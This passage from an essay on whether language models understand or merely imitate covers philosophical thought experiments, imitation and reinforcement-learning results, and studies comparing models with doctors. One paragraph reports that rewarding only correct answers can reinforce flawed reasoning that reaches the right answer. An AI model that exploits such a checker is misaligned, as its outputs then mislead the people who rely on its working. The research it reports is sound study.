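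O receives only the messages, which are traces of what A and B wanted to convey. Bender and Koller conclude that O cannot work back from them to the intentions and the things, and that its use of language must eventually diverge from B's. This follows only if many different ways of attaching words to things fit the messages equally well. That is plausible for a few months of chat between two people, but less so for a large library, where an attentive reader would learn that coconuts grow on palms, float, have a hard shell and hold a drinkable liquid. Few things other than coconuts fit that description. Bender and Koller can reply that "palm", "float" and "shell" are also only words to O. They are right that words need to be connected to the world somewhere, but this doesn't tell us how many connections are needed, and a few might be enough to settle what most other words refer to.

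Bender's 2023 lecture slides add a comparison with babies, who don't learn a language from television or radio alone and need to interact with people. This is real evidence about babies, but it transfers poorly to models, which train on thousands of times more language than any child hears. Television also comes with pictures, so the finding is better evidence that babies need interaction than that they need to see what words refer to.

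### How the predictions fared

Elizabeth Weil, who profiled Bender for New York magazine in 2023, says the octopus paper aimed to show what language models can and cannot do. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, the leading public model of 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They expected this weakness to last. They wrote that, whether or not passing a test of conversation would prove intelligence, a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive one because it couldn't connect its words to the world.

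A current chatbot gives sensible answers to the bear question. It usually advises A not to run, to make herself look large and to keep the sticks between herself and the animal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chatbot could be nearly copying its training data. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas the web is full of leaflets about bears, and the training data now includes the octopus story itself. The prediction was still wrong, though, because it was not limited to emergencies that people had never discussed.

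Bender and Koller's second example was arithmetic. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that this was beyond "any pure LM". A commenter on Manheim's essay calls that phrase his favourite example of moved goalposts. The claim was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2020. Two months earlier, Brown and colleagues had introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had only been pretrained on text, so it was a pure language model. Shown a few examples first, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found 17. Near-copying can't explain that result, although the errors show that GPT-3 had not fully mastered addition.

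Bender and Koller argued that training on form gives a system no access to meaning, and that the system will therefore fail sensitive tests. Where the expected failures don't appear, as in these results, a defender of the argument must accept either that the models have gained some access to meaning or that a system can do these tasks without it. A defender can take the second option and still deny that the models understand. But the octopus's failure to help with the bear is then no longer evidence for that denial, and the thought experiment only illustrates it.

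Bender's later *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (2023) fits the second option better. It asks whether readers could learn to understand Thai if they were alone, with unlimited time, in a vast library of Thai books that had no pictures and no words in any other language. Most people feel that they would learn which characters follow which but still not understand the language. Nobody in the thought experiment fails a task, so the argument rests entirely on the reader's sense of what understanding would be like. That sense is a poor guide to what a system could extract from billions of pages.

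Pictures are one way of tying words to the world. Bender and Koller considered a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They argued that it could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because it never learned that the word "dog" goes with dogs. Developers now train models on images together with the words that describe them, and the best-known chatbots can answer such questions. They can at least pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could not do. Bender concedes that models of images and text may achieve understanding as mapping, though only thinly. Linking "dog" to patches of a photograph is indeed a long way from grasping why somebody mentions a dog. But if understanding can be thin, it is a matter of degree. Bender's concession also covers most of the systems that the public now uses, so "without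 any reference to meaning" is too strong a description of them.

### Searle's room

Bender and Koller expected their octopus to be found out, whereas the philosopher John Searle assumed from the start that the machine performs perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued against the claim that a computer understands stories if it runs the right program. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a reader says no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Programs of the time could answer such questions too.

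Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese, which he doesn't understand. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and he uses a rulebook in English to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

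One objection is that Searle is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands. He answers that he could memorise the rules, throw away the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols mean. Another objection is that the program should run in a robot with a camera. He answers that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. Salvaggio makes the same point about the railway timetable.

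Searle's reply to the first objection is weaker than it seems. A man who had memorised the rules could tell a Chinese speaker that the customer in the story hadn't eaten the hamburger, but he couldn't tell an English speaker. He would have two separate sets of abilities, and his report in English that he doesn't understand would cover only the English set. Most people's intuition still favours Searle, but it was formed by thinking about people with ordinary memories, and following the rules for one reply might take such a person centuries.

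Searle's argument applies to every program, however it works, so even someone who accepts it gets little help in deciding whether language models are imitators. The rule book might require Searle to keep a running record, in symbols he can't read, of what each customer has ordered, eaten and paid for. A machine that answered from such a record would have model-based competence, and Searle would still deny that it understands. His argument therefore can't be used to distinguish model-based competence from strong imitation. He also doesn't dispute functional understanding, since his story assumes the room has it.

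### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), another philosopher, Ned Block, described a machine to argue against the idea that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly to whatever people say. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Programmers with enough time could list all those in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would pass any conversation test that fits into an hour. Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

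Nobody could ever build this table. Even if the judge typed 1,500 words in the hour and had only two words to choose from at each point, the table would need a reply for each of 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴⁵⁰, possible sequences. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block anticipated this objection and answered that he was refuting a definition. A definition of intelligence has to give the right verdict on any machine we can coherently describe, including one too big to fit in the universe.

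This is convincing as a point about definitions, but not as a reason to doubt a real machine, because any real machine must work without the table. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque describes a version of Searle's room in which a person who can't add uses a book to find the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so a book of ordinary size would have to contain some procedure for addition. A person who had memorized that procedure would be able to add.

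A language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. If it responds well across an enormous range of questions, it must exploit regularities that let it replace a lookup table too large to build. For addition, it is hard to see what those regularities could be other than the rules of arithmetic. For a medical case, they might be facts about disease or patterns in how doctors write about disease. Like the count of skill combinations, the size of the table rules out near-copying as a general explanation but does not rule out strong imitation.

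The combinatorial reply also has force only when the test is open-ended. A lookup table for a fixed exam of 300 multiple-choice questions needs just 300 entries, the same as the answer key. Even for an open-ended test, the reply relies not only on the score but also on the fact that the machine's memory is far too small to hold the table. To that extent, Block was right that behaviour alone doesn't settle what produced it.

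### Tests made for people

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to the parrots paper's co-author of the same surname, has a more practical reason for distrusting test scores. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence", which works by mechanisms unlike ours. Her objection is that current tests can't show whether a machine understands, which leaves open the possibility that one could.

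Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, set out the problem in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They report a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT's release, that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who replied, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Mitchell and Krakauer think part of the problem is that tests of models carry over an assumption from human psychology that a high score indicates understanding. This holds for people taking a reading test, but a model may reach the same score through statistical shortcuts that no human reader could find or use, as BERT did with its telltale words.

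A high score on a licensing exam may not show that a model would treat patients well, because the model prepares without the ward rounds that a student goes through. The score might still predict good treatment, or might predict it only for patients who describe their symptoms as neatly as exam writers do.

Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a committee found no trickery. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed almost every time. He had been watching for tiny movements his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps. A test that measures arithmetic in schoolchildren had instead measured Hans's remarkable ability to read people.

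Pfungst exposed the horse Clever Hans with a better test, without needing a theory of what horses are. Melanie Mitchell wants researchers to study AI in the same way, using methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer. She and Krakauer leave open the possibility that models have a different kind of understanding from ours, one that works best on tasks that draw on huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding works best where knowledge is scarce and causes matter. If so, even a fair exam would make models look more capable than they are if it was built on recorded knowledge. A model's exam score will mean what a student's does once someone has shown that models with higher scores also do better with patients.

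## Can an imitator outperform the experts it learned from?

Language models learn from millions of people who make different mistakes, and a model that imitates all of them can be more accurate than any one of them. A model that scores higher than the experts may therefore still be imitating them. Many people reason that it cannot be, since a copy is at best as good as the original, but that would be sound if the model had learned from a single person who made no mistakes.

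### Choosing the most likely answer

Suppose a thousand experts answer a question with one right answer and ten plausible wrong ones. Each expert has a 40 per cent chance of being right and a 6 per cent chance of giving each wrong answer. A model trained on their answers gets the lowest penalty by learning exactly these percentages. If it then draws its answer in these proportions, it will be right 40 per cent of the time, like the experts. At temperature zero it always gives the most likely answer, which is the right one, so it would score 100 per cent on questions like this, although it has learned only what experts tend to write.

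The temperature doesn't have to be zero. A temperature of one half squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of a right answer is then

0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) = 0.16 / 0.196 ≈ 82 per cent.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version. They write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and assume that each of the k experts is equally likely to have answered any question in the training data. The model with the lowest penalty then learns the average

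f(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)) / k.

If the model samples from this average unchanged, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature, it can beat the best expert if the average's most likely answer is right more often than that expert is. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. It can even happen with a single expert, if that expert's mistakes are random.

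### When the teachers share their mistakes

Picking the most likely answer works like a vote. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 per cent.

If eleven advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. But if all eleven learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single adviser.

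Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose the textbook misleads every adviser on one question in five, and on the others each adviser is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is now right only 77 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven just under 80 per cent. No committee could exceed 80 per cent.

Shared mistakes can also make an imitator worse than its teachers. If 30 per cent of experts answer a question correctly and 50 per cent repeat a popular misconception, a model that imitates them at temperature zero gives the misconception every time.

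Averaging can favour an answer that is no expert's first choice. If one expert gives answer A 55 per cent of the time and C 45 per cent, and another gives B 55 per cent and C 45 per cent, C leads the average with 45 per cent, against 27.5 per cent each for A and B. But averaging can't rank the right answer above a wrong one that every expert prefers to it, and if no expert would ever give the right answer, its share of the average is zero.

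This limit applies to each decision, and a long task contains many. Suppose a task takes forty decisions and experts get each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently. An expert then completes the whole task without error about 1.5 per cent of the time. An imitator that always makes the experts' most likely decision completes it without error every time, as long as the experts' habits cover the situations that come up. So even a faultless result that no expert has produced may come from imitation.

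### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on written records of games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The models learned to predict the next character in a record and never received the rules or a picture of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

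At a temperature close to zero, the models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of roughly 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent, so this was a large gain over the best players in the 1,000 group. The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

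The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think those players' moves were too alike, and they did find less variety in that group, though they could measure it only in common positions. In their explanation, a player rated 1,000 is like one rated 1,500 with some random errors added, but random errors don't account for the difference between 1,500 and 2,000, so removing the errors of 1,500-rated players doesn't supply the ideas they lack.

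There is evidence that the successful models had some representation of chess. Zhang and colleagues found that the activity inside their model differed according to which side was winning. Most positions are unique after about fifteen moves, so a model can't simply count the moves that earlier players chose. To imitate the average player in a new position, it has to treat that position as similar to ones in its training data in the ways that matter. The experiment shows that a model trained to imitate players can play better than they do. Strong imitation, as an explanation of how a model answers, also requires that nothing inside the model represents the subject, and the ratings don't support that. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their models found solutions beyond human experts, and they say explicitly that removing errors is no evidence of this.

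### Combining what different experts know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can surpass its teachers. The first, skill denoising, is the removal of errors. In skill selection, a model answers each question as the relevant specialists would. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several specialists to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

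To study these separately, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who were each right about some facts and wrong about others. For denoising, they gave each of 100 experts the correct version of only 20 per cent of the facts and replaced the rest at random. A model trained on paragraphs by all of them completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at temperature zero.

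Selection works even when the experts' errors are not random, because specialists write more about their own subject than other people do. Imagine that a lawyer writes 90 per cent of the text about law and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a cryptographer writes the other 10 per cent and is right 30 per cent of the time. A model that imitates the mixture is right about law with probability

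0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent.

If the same figures hold in reverse for cryptography, the model scores 84 per cent on an exam divided equally between the subjects, and each specialist scores 60. The model doesn't need a low temperature to outperform them. In the simulation, Abreu and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy from a model that learned from experts who each knew 1 per cent of the facts, given enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew.

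This explains much of what impresses people about chatbots. No person could pass professional exams in law, chemistry and medicine in the same afternoon, but a model that imitates the right specialist for each question might. Diagnosis of well-documented diseases may be another case where averaging and selection are enough.

Generalisation was harder. Suppose one expert knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows who the town's mayor is. Nobody has written down the answer to "Who is the mayor of the composer's birthplace?" Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20 per cent for shortcuts based on which names occur together. More varied wording in the training text raised the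 model's score to 37 per cent.

When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because each fact is known to some expert. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* cites a similar mathematical result that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps than if it answers at once. An imitator that writes out many steps can therefore go well beyond what any teacher knew. But Abreu and colleagues exclude skill discovery, the invention of a method that no teacher had, from their account.

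### Rewarding correct answers

All of these results are about models that learn only by predicting text, but current models are also trained with reinforcement learning on answers checked for correctness. One round of that training works as follows.

1. The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight, with enough randomness for them to differ.
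2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Then it goes on to other problems.

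In the widely used method called GRPO, the third step calculates an "advantage" for attempt i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

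Reinforcement learning with a checker removes the limit on averaging in an important class of cases. If 30 per cent of experts get a question right and 50 per cent repeat a misconception, a model that imitates them and always gives its most likely answer will always get that question wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the model starts from the experts' mix of answers, so about three attempts in ten succeed. Training makes the answers that pass the checker more likely, and after enough rounds the right answer overtakes the misconception. Whether the improvement carries over to new questions depends on what the model has learned from the ones it practised on.

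*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of this method. The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1 per cent of the time. The training therefore teaches the model least about problems it almost never solves, even though those are where it most needs new ideas.

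The checker can also reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts a model's written working short and measures how much the answer changes, to test whether the answer depends on the working. It concludes that rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure that it does. A correct answer that follows plausible steps is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

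Developers combine this training with imitation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made two models. For R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. For R1, it first trained the model to imitate selected worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on checked answers, then more imitation, and finally reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits the models' reasoning to hard questions, a reliable checker and computing power. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used examples that people had annotated and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. So imitation probably accounts for more of a model's skill at judging essays than of its skill at algebra.

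### New ability or greater reliability?

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to check and reconsider its own work during training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training gives a model abilities that it lacked, or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared models before and after the training by a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

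pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues reason that if the trained model has gained new abilities, it should solve more problems than the original even when both have hundreds of attempts.

It didn't. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 competition problems that it had not practised.

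| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training nearly tripled the model's score on one attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. On the problems it had practised, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 per cent after 150 steps to 42.5 per cent after 450, but much of this later improvement did not carry over to new problems. On one 30-problem mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the original model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes some solutions that the original model could already produce more likely and others less likely.

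A model can achieve a high pass@k by guessing. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest problems. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, the untrained model had produced at least one valid solution. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the result, although the sample they checked by hand was small.

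They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve. The original model gained new methods from a teacher but only greater reliability from practice, which is nearly the opposite of what one might expect. They contrast this limited gain from practice with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games, and kept improving. A language model has far more possible moves at each step than a Go program, so it needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, but that pretraining also keeps it close to familiar solutions.

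Later work has challenged this conclusion. The ProRL method trains models for much longer, on more varied tasks, and regularly updates the reference copy of the model used to limit how far it drifts. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this training kept extending what models could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but progress stopped on others.

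Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability can itself amount to a new ability. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time completes all five only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, the model completes all five 17 per cent of the time. The researchers trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success rates on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse during training.

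The five-step example is less decisive than Wang and colleagues suggest. They count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails in all 128 attempts, but with 1,024 attempts the weaker model would have a 92 per cent chance of solving this one at least once. The argument gets much stronger as solutions get longer. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time completes a twenty-step solution about once in 29 billion attempts, which is too rare for us to say that it can already solve the problem and is merely unreliable. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in more than a third of its attempts.

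Nobody knows everything in an ordinary model's training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this difficulty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on puzzles in which it replaces strings of letters with single letters according to fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right final letter, but set many problems whose ordinary solution was too long for the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the original model failed every problem in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, sixteen attempts were enough to solve such problems. The model had learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused them.

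In the same experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but then stopped improving because it also copied invalid steps that appeared in successful solutions. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in failures.

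They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. It learned one shortcut that it had not been shown and did not need for its training problems, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. This is good evidence that the training can build procedures out of simpler parts. But the new skill is modest, because it reaches a familiar result in fewer steps. The original models failed partly because they had too little room to write, and might have solved many of the problems the long way if allowed to.

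Other work from 2026 supports Yue and colleagues' findings about standard reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of each model's ability, and then applied reinforcement learning, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the original models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller test in which the original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they had not tried ProRL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internals and concludes that the training changes which outputs they produce without changing how they represent arithmetic errors.

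Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. By that standard, short runs of the usual training mostly make models more reliable, while longer or better-designed training sometimes lets them find new solutions. Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters. Most companies don't release the versions of their leading models from before this training, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison where it would matter most.

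Neither answer settles whether the models are imitators in the sense of the parrot view. If a pretrained model already solves 69 per cent of competition problems in 256 attempts, those solutions might come from patterns in text or from representations of the mathematics that the model acquired in pretraining.

### What strong imitation predicts

A model that is a strong imitator should make fewer careless errors than any individual expert and cover more subjects. It should also combine facts that different people have written down, especially when it can write out its steps. Outperforming experts in these ways is therefore poor evidence against imitation, however large the margin.

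If strong imitation is right, a model should do worse than the average expert on questions where most experts make the same mistake, because a model that gives the most likely answer will make that mistake more consistently than they do. Examiners could collect such questions to test this. A high score would still need careful interpretation, since the training text may contain the correct answer, perhaps in the work of a few specialists who write a great deal about the subject. If examiners can rule that out, averaging and selection no longer explain the score. Open mathematical problems are a natural test because no expert knows the answer, although a proof may still consist of steps that many mathematicians would take.

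A defender of the parrot view can reply that reinforcement learning produces better patterns of text without giving the model any grasp of what the text is about. That is possible, but this hypothesis differs from strong imitation. The model would answer correctly because training with a checker reinforced patterns that lead to right answers, including some that human experts don't use. The defender would have to explain why those patterns keep working on problems that weren't used in training.

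## Models against doctors: what the diagnostic studies show

Medicine is a good place to compare near-copying, strong imitation and model-based competence. Hospitals keep millions of unpublished patient records, so a diagnostic test can use cases that a model has almost certainly never seen. Doctors can take the same test, and later investigations usually show which diagnosis was right.

The fullest comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in the journal *Science* on 30 April 2026. They tested o1-preview and o1, early reasoning models that OpenAI released in late 2024 and has since replaced. They ran six experiments, one involving real emergency patients.

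### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency cases came from 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers took the text of each record as it stood at triage (when staff decide how urgent a case is), after the emergency doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two experienced hospital doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness, with no more than five entries.

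Two other doctors graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84 per cent of the lists and the other for 94 per cent. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
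| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission its lead had shrunk to two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points. The graders gave the same score just over half the time, so the grades are fairly rough. Two doctors also can't represent the whole profession, and these two had to work from text alone, whereas a doctor in the department can see how ill a patient looks. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that his main conclusion was that the model works with the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). That seems right for diagnosis from written records at one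 hospital. But he and his co-authors acknowledge that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that an exact diagnosis can wait.

### The other five experiments

The remaining experiments used o1-preview and written cases. Most of the doctors' results came from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

| Cases | Task | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
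| 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | List possible diagnoses | True diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Write up the reasoning | Full marks for 78 of 80 write-ups | Full marks for 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| 5 cases about treatment | Decide what to do next | Median score 89% | Median 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
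| 6 cases never released to the public | Diagnose and justify | Median score 97% | Median 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test | About as good as GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |

The teaching cases produced one of the widest gaps, but they are the weakest evidence against imitation. Graders used a ten-point scale to score how well each write-up documented clinical reasoning, such as whether it summed up the problem and justified the order of the diagnoses. A system that had learned to write like the best teaching notes would score very well even if it had worked nothing out. On the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the dangerous "cannot-miss" conditions each initial list of diagnoses included. The model's median was 92 per cent, which was not significantly better than the doctors'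 or GPT-4's.

o1-preview's results on the treatment cases are harder to attribute to good style, because experts had agreed in advance which decisions should earn points. GPT-4's median score was 42 per cent, less than half of o1-preview's. However, there were only five cases, and answers can earn more points under a scoring guide by mentioning more things, which a model can do faster than a tired doctor.

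Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first posted this work as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. That version had 79 emergency cases and slightly lower scores for everyone. "Superhuman" was no longer in the title when *Science* published the study, but the abstract still includes the claim that the model outperformed doctors in all the experiments. That claim is too strong for the cannot-miss conditions and the six unreleased cases.

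### Could the model have remembered the cases?

The journal cases may have been in o1-preview's training data, since they are well known and published with their solutions. The model's pretraining data ended in October 2023, so Brodeur and colleagues compared cases published before and after that date. The model's list included the true diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases and 73.5 per cent of the later ones. If the date made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 59 per cent of the time (p = 0.59).

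This doesn't rule out an effect of memory, because the samples were small. The percentages imply 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval for the drop of minus 10 to plus 23 percentage points. That range is consistent with no memory effect or a substantial one. The later score alone is more informative. The model found the true diagnosis in 25 of 34 hard cases that its pretraining could not have included, and a system that relied on stored solutions should have failed nearly all of them.

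The six unreleased cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and researchers have kept them private so that no program can memorise them. The model scored 20 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 41 (p = 0.055). The comparison with doctors who had GPT-4's help gave a p-value of 0.076. Six cases are too few to establish that the model is better than doctors. They are more useful as evidence against near-copying, because that depends on the model's own score rather than its lead over doctors. A model that relied on near-copying should do badly on unreleased cases, but this model's median score was 97 per cent.

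The emergency patients provide the best evidence, because their records are private and their cases are ordinary ones that nobody had tidied up for teaching. A model can't have diagnosed them by nearly copying those records. But most people who arrive at an emergency department have a condition that thousands of published reports describe, so the illnesses themselves were probably not new to the model.

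### How the same models can fail 80 per cent of the time

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA Network Open two weeks before the Science study, seemed to find the opposite. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved in steps from an initial list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time but failed on differential diagnosis more than 80 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure probably fits only the better models, since Slovenske novice's *Chat GPT ni rešitev* gives a range from about 60 to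 over 90 per cent.

The failure rate depends heavily on how the questions work. They ask the reader to select all the answers that apply, and Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question about the differential offers ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently. It gets the whole question right with probability

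0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20 per cent,

so it fails 80 per cent of the time. Even a model that judged 97 per cent of the options correctly would fail about a quarter of such questions. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, which leaves one decision to get wrong.

The study's other measure, accuracy, evidently gives credit for partly correct answers, and every model averaged between 81 and 90 per cent on it across all the questions. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area, about 21 points below final diagnosis, but that gap is much smaller than the one between 90 per cent success and 80 per cent failure.

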